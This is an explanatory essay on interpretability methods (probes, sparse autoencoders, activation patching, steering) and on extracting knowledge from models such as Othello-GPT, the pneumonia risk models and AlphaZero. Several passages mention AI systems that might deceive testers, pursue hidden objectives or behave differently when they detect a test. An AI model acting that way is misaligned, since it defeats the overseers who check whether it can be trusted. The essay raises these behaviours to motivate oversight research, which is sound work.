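# Extracting scientific knowledge from trained models and understanding the models themselves

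## Two questions about a trained model, and the tools used for both

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that no programmer writes. Engineers choose the training data, the layout of the network and the rule that adjusts the parameters after each error, and repeated adjustment sets the parameters' values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what models have learned, mainly by examining the numbers a network computes between input and output.

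Researchers study the internals of trained networks for two purposes. A network that predicts chess moves or protein structures unusually well may have learned regularities that human experts have missed, and some researchers want to extract them. Others want to understand the network itself, including how it reaches its outputs, what it is optimizing for, and whether anyone should rely on it. Both groups use the same few tools, so their work is easy to confuse.

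A small network called Othello-GPT shows how the two questions differ. Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the lines of enemy discs that it traps. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language model on Othello games written as lists of moves. Its only task was to continue a list with a legal move. It was given no board or rules, but it learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. One question is what the network has learned about Othello. The other is how it produces a move, whether by keeping track of the board or by exploiting some pattern in lists of moves that usually gives a legal one.

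The question about Othello is ambiguous because it could be about the network or the game. A *claim about the model* states what a network represents or computes, and it is true or false regardless of what the outside world is like. For example, Othello-GPT has learned the rule about trapped discs. A *claim about the domain* is about the subject the network was trained on, and it needs evidence from outside the network. For example, Othello has this rule, and would have it even if nobody had ever trained a network on the game.

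Suppose a unit in a protein network responds to a certain short stretch of amino acids. That response is a fact about the model, and a few thousand test sequences are enough to confirm or refute it. Whether the stretch does anything in a living cell is a question about the domain, and it can't be settled by running the network. *Knowledge extraction* means studying a trained model to reach claims about the domain. *Oversight* means checking a model's aims and behaviour well enough to decide whether to trust, correct or withhold it, which depends on claims about the model.

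A second game-playing network shows why a model's aims need investigating. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a network trained to predict the next character in records of human chess games carried an estimate of the players' strength in its activations. It would be wrong to treat this network as a chess engine trying to win, because its training rewarded predicting the move a player of that strength would make, including blunders.

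### Who asks which question

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the case for oversight. He worries that training could unintentionally produce systems that deceive people or seek power. Talking to such a system is a poor way to find out, because it may deceive the tester too. Amodei wants a check, like a medical scan, that is highly likely to find tendencies to lie, flaws in safeguards and other faults, and he gave 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most model problems. Barez and colleagues add two reasons not to rely on behavioural tests alone. Two models can produce the same outputs through different computations, one of which fails in new conditions, and a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. They also concede that much of this work assumes that understanding a model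 makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

Amodei's essay also touches on the other purpose, extracting scientific knowledge. Amodei writes that models now predict DNA and protein sequences well, but the patterns they find are often hard for humans to understand and give no biological insight. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, goes much further. Its 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* forecasts that drawing insights out of superhuman models will become one of the primary ways of doing science. The essay's leading example is Evo 2, a model of genomes from the Arc Institute. A proposal known as microscope AI goes further still and would have people act on the extracted knowledge instead of deploying the model as an agent. Goodfire also argues that scientific models are a good testing ground for interpretability tools, because their training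 data come from the physical world and so supply a ground truth. This is a fair point, but the ground truth covers only what biologists already know, and the purpose of extraction is to find what they don't.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two purposes as model audit and scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known answers or legal and ethical norms, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. Auditors may also care about things that correspond to nothing in the world, such as how a model behaves on impossible inputs. The paper argues that scientists should put a model through several rounds of audit before drawing conclusions from it. Treating the auditor as better informed than the model suits the paper's running example, a model that predicts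 exam grades. It suits oversight of a language model less well, because nobody has a list of the model's true aims to check against.

Understanding a model is commonly confused with understanding the domain it was trained on. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (2023) reviewed attempts to match the insides of networks to human concepts and found it unclear whether their goal was to understand the model or the domain. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) use a philosophers' distinction between understanding *of* a model and understanding *with* it, and warn that a more detailed account of a network's workings is more informative about the network itself. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) say more bluntly in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world.

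Barez and colleagues trace the history of these tools back to the 1980s, when computer scientists were looking for concepts inside small networks. Probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, when language researchers wanted to know whether networks had learned grammar. Sparse autoencoders descend from a neuroscience theory of how the brain encodes images. Groups concerned with safety then did much to scale these methods up. Anthropic, for instance, used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in one of its commercial language models, and researchers later applied the method to biologists' models. Posner and colleagues describe the tools as products of AI safety research that others have recently applied to scientific models, which is right about the last few years but slightly oversimplifies the longer history.

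### Activations and probes

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It processes a list of moves in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a vector *h*, a row of *d* numbers, for each move, and the next layer takes these vectors and adds something to them. The numbers are the network's *activations*. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input, so they are the natural place to look for information the network has computed about a particular game.

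A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read a chosen property off *h*. To build one for the square d5, researchers run the network on many games and store *h* after each move. By replaying the game they also note what was on d5 at that moment. The stored vectors are the input and the notes are the labels. A linear probe then computes

p = softmax(W·h + b)

where W has one row of weights for each possible answer, b is a constant for each answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone. The output is a guess about d5, along with an accuracy on games that the probe has not met. Each row of W is also a direction in the space of activations, and such a direction can serve as a *concept vector*, a stand-in for "d5 is empty" or whatever the label was.

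The first probes on Othello-GPT classified each square as black, white or blank. Linear probes did badly at this, but probes with an extra non-linear layer had an error rate of only 1.7%, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). This suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes succeeded when the labels were changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

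A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" gives the right answer in all four combinations, so a linear probe cannot recover colour from a network that stores ownership. The earlier failure came from labelling discs by colour, even though the network already represented the board.

A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. When researchers trained the same non-linear probes on a network with random parameters, the probes still got nearly three squares in four right, an error rate of 26.2%. Even random arithmetic on a list of moves preserves a good deal of information about the moves, and some squares are easy to guess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, a linear probe on an untrained network missed players' Elo ratings,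 the standard measure of chess strength, by only 215 points on average, because most of the ratings lay in a narrow range. The researchers switched to a harder test, telling players below 1550 from players above 2050, and the probe did much better on the trained network than on the untrained one. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*. Low selectivity suggests that the probe's score comes from its own capacity to fit patterns.

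### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label. This is a drawback for oversight, since a model may have a fault that nobody has imagined. It nearly rules out probes for knowledge extraction, because people already know about any property they can label.

The obvious alternative, examining what each of the network's individual units (neurons) responds to, mostly fails. Freiesleben and colleagues show a unit from an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees, and they conclude that learning about the world from single elements of a network is hopeless. The leading explanation is *superposition*. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons and almost at right angles to the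 others. The directions interfere a little, but because most features are absent from most inputs, the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that tries to recover those directions without any labels. Its input is *h*. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of coefficients *z*, often several times as long:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b)

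ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of directions f₁, f₂ and so on, which together form the dictionary:

ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction loss, which measures the gap between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The other term penalizes the size of the coefficients, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, which makes the result sparse. Penalizing the number of non-zero coefficients would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also usually fix the length of each direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink its coefficients and lengthen its directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the result any sparser.

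Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary holds f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation h = (3, 4) equals both 3f₁ + 4f₂ and 5f₃. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which has a single active feature. The penalty also makes that feature's coefficient, z, slightly too small. With f₃ alone, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest coefficients, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

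The toy case also shows that the method assumes the network computes with the features the SAE favors. The SAE would favor f₃ even if the network computed with f₁ and f₂ separately.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a short list of active features for each input, but doesn't label them. A person, or now often another language model, looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description. Board games are useful for testing SAEs because the true board state is known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) scored SAEs on how well their features could recover the board state. An SAE on the first layer of a chess network, where linear probes find hardly any board information, scored 0.01 out of a possible 1. The score should be low there, since a method that found a board in that layer could not be trusted. Most scientific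 models have no known answer to check features against, and Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction and sparsity scores have not reliably led to better results in use.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Probes and SAEs only observe. The remaining tools change the activations while the network is running and record what happens to the output.

*Activation patching* needs two inputs that differ in the property under study. For Othello-GPT, one could take two games of equal length that end with a different player holding d5 and the board otherwise much the same, so that some move is legal after game A and illegal after game B. Researchers run the network on game A and save its activations, then run it on game B and note its output. They then run game B again, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place, such as the fourth layer at the latest move, with those saved from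 game A. If the network now gives high probability to the move that is legal only after A, that place carries the relevant information in a form that later layers respond to. Bereska and Gavves give an example from a language model, in which patching activations from a sentence about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower changes the predicted city from Paris to Rome. The size of the effect is the difference in some score, such as the probability of the move, between the runs with and without the patch. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position maps where the information travels.

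A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss a component that matters. Suppose two parts of a network each hold the owner of d5, and either is enough for the right answer. Copying one part from A into B will produce A's answer, which shows that the part is sufficient. Copying B's version of that part into A will change nothing, because A's other part is still enough. If the network needs both parts, copying one from A into B won't produce A's answer, but copying one from B into A will disrupt it.

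*Ablation* removes something instead of importing it. The researcher replaces the activations of a component with zeros, with their average over many inputs, or with values from an unrelated input, and measures how much worse the network does. Zeros are the crudest choice, since they can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal running, and damage of that kind reveals little about the component's job. A finer version removes one direction *w*, such as a direction from a linear probe, and leaves the rest of the vector in place:

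h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w

After this step *h′* has no component along *w*, and that probe can no longer read anything from it.

*Steering* adds a direction *v* to the model's activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, from an SAE's dictionary, or from subtracting the average activation over inputs that lack a property from the average over inputs that have it. Researchers used steering to settle the question about Othello-GPT. They added the probe directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" to the activations so that the internal board no longer matched the game. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The original experiments had needed several rounds of optimisation through a non-linear probe for each edit, but with the better labels, adding one vector at each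 layer was enough.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Those edits were necessary because even an accurate probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. A layer may compute something that no later layer uses, or a property may be readable only because it tends to accompany another property that the network does use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present, and as a source of hypotheses about what the network does with it. Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention that changes the output in the way the hypothesis predicts.

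Interventions can also mislead. If ablation changes nothing, the network may still use the information and hold a second copy elsewhere. If steering works, the added vector may have disturbed several features at once, or produced the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network never uses on its own. The Othello-GPT result is stronger than most because the prediction was specific. After the edit, the network's moves shifted towards those that would be legal on one particular altered board.

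How much this matters depends on how the finding will be used. An alarm for dangerous states only needs the relevant information to be present in the model, and Barez and colleagues accept probes for that purpose. Determining what a model aims at requires more than that. For example, a language model processing a novel about a swindler presumably represents deceit somewhere in its activations, but this doesn't show that the model is deceiving its reader.

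Knowledge extraction also needs evidence that the model uses the information, but for a different reason. A scientific model is worth studying because it predicts well, and that success doesn't support information that plays no part in its predictions. Othello-GPT passes this test because its moves depend on its internal representation of the board. Researchers know that this representation matches the real board only because they can replay the game.

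## What each kind of finding has to establish

Unlike Othello-GPT's internal board, most findings about trained networks can't be checked against a known answer. How much a researcher then has to show depends on whether people want to use the finding to learn about the world or to decide whether to trust the model.

### Two chains of steps

Researchers have to establish six things before a candidate finding, X, counts as extracted knowledge. In a protein model, X might be that a certain short stretch of amino acids helps a protein bind zinc.

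1. *The model represents X.* Probes and sparse autoencoders supply evidence for this.
2. *The model uses X.* Patching, ablation and steering can test this.
3. *X holds in the data.* A model can overfit, which means treating an accident of its training examples as a pattern, so researchers look for X in data that played no part in training.
4. *X holds in the world.* Every dataset records some part of the world under particular conditions, and those conditions can create patterns of their own.
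5. *X is new to people.*
6. *People can grasp X*, at least well enough to state it, test it and act on it.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the model, and step 4 is a claim about the domain. McCormick (2026) argues in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* that good predictions don't justify moving from step 3 to step 4. When data contain very many variables, most of them proxies for what the scientist cares about, many incompatible mechanisms fit the observations about equally well. Accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are then too little evidence that a given mechanism is the right one.

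How much step 6 requires is debatable. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries that AI systems will make discoveries in concepts that don't map onto human ones, and that nobody will be able to use them. But Carter also mentions metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken although nobody fully understands how it works. People did understand that the drug helps, and they could test that in animals and then in clinical trials. So X can pass step 6 without anyone explaining why it is true.

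Oversight has a shorter chain.

1. *The model represents X, or pursues it.* Here X may be a false regularity, a shortcut or a hidden objective, meaning an aim that the model acts on and does not disclose.
2. *X persists outside the test.* Some models behave differently when they detect a test.
3. *The check missed nothing important.*

X doesn't have to be true or new here, since a model that acts on a falsehood can do as much damage as one that acts on a truth. Step 3 is the hard part because it is a claim about everything in the model, including the parts that nobody has examined. Extraction has no equivalent step. Clearing a model for use requires all three steps, but correcting or withholding it doesn't require step 3, because a single confirmed fault is reason enough, whatever else the check missed.

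### The rule about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. The project trained several kinds of model on hospital records. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 being chance and 1.0 perfect. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each patient characteristic a weight and adds up the weights, reached 0.77.

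Another program learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, Caruana recalls that the project's doctors thought this was probably a real pattern in the data. They consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once and perhaps sent them straight to intensive care. According to the 2015 paper, this care worked so well that asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients.

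A made-up example shows how such a pattern arises. Suppose that pneumonia would kill 25% of asthmatics and 15% of other patients if they stayed at home. Intensive care cuts a patient's risk of death by 70%, and an ordinary ward cuts it by 25%. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care and everyone else goes to a ward, the records will show that 7.5% of the asthmatics and about 11% of the others died. A model that predicts a 7.5% risk for asthmatics matches the records, but a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, and 25% of them would die.

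The researchers knew about this weakness in their data, which covered only patients admitted to hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, warned that any model trained on these data had actually learned to predict the risk of death in hospital. Cooper et al. (1997), who compared eight of the project's models, wrote that they had to assume a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but Cooper et al. considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have had to stay at home.

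The models' accuracy did not reveal the problem either, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Seven of the eight models could identify the safest tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom all but one or two survived.

The asthma rule therefore gets as far as step 3 of extraction, because the program clearly used it and the pattern was in the records. It fails at step 4 if X is the medical claim that asthma protects people with pneumonia. It might still be true that prompt, aggressive treatment greatly reduces deaths from pneumonia, but that would be a finding about hospitals and would need its own evidence.

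The usual explanation of the pattern rests on the doctors' judgement and is less secure than most retellings suggest. The slides for Caruana's 2017 talk *Transparent ML* add that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner, which would be a second cause. Some of them may then have already been at lower risk when they reached the hospital. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021), a study of intensive care patients with severe sepsis, found that 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can't explain the gap, because all of these patients were there, but other differences between the groups might. None of this would justify sending asthmatics with pneumonia home, because the pneumonia records contain no one who stayed home.

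The same finding was useful as a safety check. The team needed to know whether a model would send the wrong people home, and the asthma rule was a strong sign that models trained on these records would. The rule was worrying because it was medically false. The team could delete it, and in the logistic regression model, which had learned the same pattern, they could change asthma's weight from negative to zero or positive.

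The team could have repaired the neural networks too, by retraining them without the asthma feature, but rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. Repairing the asthma problem could not have changed the networks' failure on step 3 of oversight. As far as the philosopher Emily Sullivan knows, nobody applied interpretability methods to the networks themselves (*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, 2022). A simpler model had learned the asthma pattern, and the researchers inferred that the networks had too.

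Two decades later Caruana and colleagues showed that the worry about other problems was reasonable. They trained a new model on 14,199 patient records from the original project. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. Each fⱼ is a curve for one patient characteristic, such as age, and gives the number of points that it adds to or takes off the total. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of characteristics. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model had only 56 such terms, so a doctor could look at all of them, and its AUROC of 0.857 beat logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data.

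The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in the latter two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised the problem with either of those two terms, although it had readable models to inspect.

Other terms fall short of a discovery for different reasons. The risk seems to drop after age 100, but the dataset has very few patients that old, and the researchers attribute the drop to mild overfitting, a failure at step 3. Patients who weren't tested for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, had a lower risk, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. That pattern holds in the records, but we learn nothing about kidneys from it. Cancer does raise the risk of death, but doctors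 already knew that. A small jump in risk at age 67 is more intriguing. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement changes people's insurance or their willingness to seek care early, but they can't determine that from the records.

Recognising that the model's asthma term was dangerous took medical knowledge, although reading the term off the model did not. Whether the term is dangerous also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. Insurers want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, and the asthma pattern describes that correctly.

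### False alarms and misses

Extraction and oversight also differ in which errors they can afford. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. A researcher has 1,000 candidate features from a model, and 20 of them are real, in whatever sense matters for the task. A screening method has a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it keeps 80% of the real ones. Its specificity is 90%, which means that it discards 90% of the rest. It keeps

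20 × 0.8 = 16 real features, and
980 × 0.1 = 98 false ones.

Suppose the 20 are unknown biological mechanisms. A laboratory runs 114 tests and makes 16 discoveries, or about one for every seven tests. Without the screen, each discovery would take about 50 tests. The false alarms are the main expense, and missing the other four mechanisms does no harm beyond leaving them unknown. A laboratory with little money might prefer a stricter screen. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, it would keep 10 real features and about 10 false ones, so about half of its tests would lead to a discovery.

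Suppose the 20 are harmful mechanisms in a model that a company wants to release. The 98 false alarms mean some extra work for engineers, but the misses are a more serious problem. If misses are independent, the screen has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of catching all 20. It would need a sensitivity of about 99.5% to have a 90% chance of catching them all.

If an overseer ran four screens and investigated every feature that any of them flagged, the chance of catching all 20 mechanisms would rise to about 97%, but there would also be about 337 false alarms. This assumes that the screens make errors independently. Four sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations probably would not, since a mechanism that one of them splits up or overlooks is one that the others may well miss too. Independence also matters within a single screen. If the 20 mechanisms were so alike that the screen caught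 either all or none of them, its chance of catching them all would be 80%.

Ambrosino and colleagues could choose how heavily to penalize a low-risk label for a patient who died, relative to a high-risk label for a survivor. With equal penalties, their rules were right about 89.9% of the 4,352 test patients but gave a low-risk label to 422 of the 451 who died. When the penalty for a missed death was 30 times as large, that number fell to 15, but accuracy fell to 44.6% because the rules labelled 2,395 survivors high risk. The project's clinicians wanted about 99% of the patients whom a model labelled low risk to survive, and the less accurate rules met that standard.

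### Opacity and weak evidence

The asthma rule came from a model that anyone could read, but it was still bad medical guidance. This fits Sullivan's argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is *link uncertainty*, rather than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

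Sullivan begins with a transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves the board was segregated. This showed how segregation *could* arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. The simulation could not establish whether segregation arises this way in real cities, and it was years before researchers found some limited evidence that it does. Learning more about how the simulation ran, or whether it ran on a computer or a board, would not have helped answer that question.

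Next Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so they can learn from the visual patterns the network finds. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. Less evidence supports its patterns, and some of them may reflect what doctors do. For example, it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspect this is because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested reveals little.

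The remaining network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five pictures of each person, its AUROC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its designers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape sexual orientation. But many of the features it tracked were grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. The three networks are equally opaque but differ greatly in what people can learn from them, so Sullivan concludes that this difference comes from the strength of the outside evidence.

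Sullivan accepts that people would learn very little from a complete black box, where they know only the inputs and outputs. They need at least a rough idea of what the network responds to. Heat maps can provide this by marking the parts of an image that influence the output. They can show, for example, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Critics point out that the comparison holds opacity fixed and varies the evidence, so it shows that evidence matters but not that opacity doesn't. Showing that would require varying the opacity with the evidence held fixed. Critics also doubt that the two can be separated so neatly, and the wolf classifier supports their doubt. Someone had to find out which feature the network was responding to before anyone could see that the feature was only weakly linked to wolves. Similarly, researchers on the pneumonia project knew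 in the abstract that hospital records might mislead them about treatment at home, but they needed a readable rule to see which patients were in danger.

Shech and Tamir, in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, also give the network's internals a larger role, arguing that analysing its hidden layers directly can improve understanding of the phenomenon. They suggest, however, that this understanding is of how features in the data relate to one another, and that expecting causal explanations as well is inappropriate. In a reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), Sullivan objects that this makes the model the focus, when scientists use models to understand something else. On Sullivan's account, the pneumonia network had captured a real empirical link but did not represent what the hospitals needed to know.

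Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan misidentifies what is missing. Networks trained on real measurements already have an empirical connection to the world, which Schelling's coins lacked, but people don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies these networks find. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. A standard example from philosophy, which Posner and colleagues repeat, shows the difference between finding a dependency and explaining it. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow as reliably as the shadow from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. Jensen's description fits the asthma case better than Sullivan's does, because the association was real but the model gave no indication of what produced it.

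The disagreement makes less practical difference to extraction than it seems to, because on either account scientists have to look outside the model, for example to the clinical trials and long-term patient studies that Sullivan mentions. Opacity gets in the way earlier. Scientists cannot test X until they can say what X is, and if no human has thought of X, they first have to get it out of the model.

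Sullivan's argument is about using a model to learn about the world. It does not reassure people who oversee models, because Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent them from understanding the model itself. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan also argues that when errors are costly, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about its inferences. For a model that helps decide which patients go home, outside evidence could come from a trial that Cooper et al. proposed, in which clinicians are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Transparency would mean that a doctor can read the model's terms, and remove them, before the trial begins.

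## Chess: finding AlphaZero's concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

Chess suits knowledge extraction because machines play it far better than people, and people have spent centuries recording what they know about it. Much of the work concerns AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero started with the rules but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It must therefore have arrived independently at any chess ideas it shares with people, and any other ideas it has might be new to them.

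AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an expected result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, explores many continuations from the position, using the network to choose which ones to follow and to evaluate the positions they reach.

### Concepts that people already had

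McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for human concepts. They treated a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 of these functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with human chess knowledge programmed into it. For each concept, they trained a separate linear probe for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

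Many of the concepts were hard to decode with probes until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, the probes' accuracy typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. Probes did poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so training had made this information easier to decode.

The researchers also tried to predict the network's expected result using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. This shows only a correlation between the concepts and the network's output, because nobody changed the activations to test whether the output would change.

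Probes need labels, so they could find only concepts that people already had. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into parts without using labels, and they could not explain most of the parts from the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or familiar information in a form that these probes cannot read, as happened with disc colours in Othello-GPT.

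In a 2022 study, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting parameters. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two replies that many strong players consider equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and two others gave it less than 8%. A strong preference in one trained network can therefore be specific to that training run.

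### Machine-only knowledge

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Several of them then tried to do this with Schut, Tomašev and colleagues in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know, including the abilities that this knowledge gives them, and M for the machine's equivalent. Most interpretability research studies the overlap, M∩H. They were looking for M−H, the knowledge that the machine has and people lack. Their standard example is the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 Go match in which AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators. AlphaGo's team put the chance of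 a human playing it at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

People learned from AlphaGo without looking inside its network. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits AlphaGo's unconventional strategies with changing how people play Go and making them better at it. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio et al., 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high, which brings professionals closer to the engines' style. But the rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it.

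Chess players, too, have picked up ideas from AlphaZero's games, such as pushing an edge pawn towards a castled king. Extracting concepts from the model therefore has to teach them something that watching the games does not. Schut and colleagues argue that people who study the games interpret them through their own concepts and will miss whatever does not fit.

### From a search tree to a concept vector

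The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that a good plan in chess is a sequence of moves that serves one or more concepts. It starts from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The versions are 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. Whatever separates them was learned late in training, so Schut and colleagues expect it to be sophisticated.

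For each position they run the search and take the line of play that AlphaZero chose. From the same search tree they take an inferior line, one that the search valued less or visited less often. If the two lines look about equally good they drop the pair, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They then run both lines through the network and record the activations after each move *t*, which gives z⁺ₜ for the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for the inferior one. The concept vector *v* is the solution to

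minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high on the concept as the inferior line after every move. Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the inequality is reversed. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so the chosen line has to win by some positive margin for the answer to be useful.

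Minimising the L1 norm leaves most of the numbers in *v* at zero. Suppose that a layer has three numbers, that the required margin is 1, and that the activations of the two lines differ by (2, 1, 0) after the first move and (2, −1, 3) after the second. The vector (0, 1, ⅔) meets both constraints with a norm of 1⅔. The vector (½, 0, 0) also meets both, with a norm of ½, so the method picks it. This vector uses only the first number, which is the only one whose difference is positive after both moves.

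Real layers are much larger, and the one Schut and colleagues used most has 16,384 numbers. They add constraints by also comparing the chosen line with inferior lines that branch off at later moves, but a line of 20 moves would still give only a few hundred constraints, which very many vectors can satisfy. The researchers accept that many of the vectors they find represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position.

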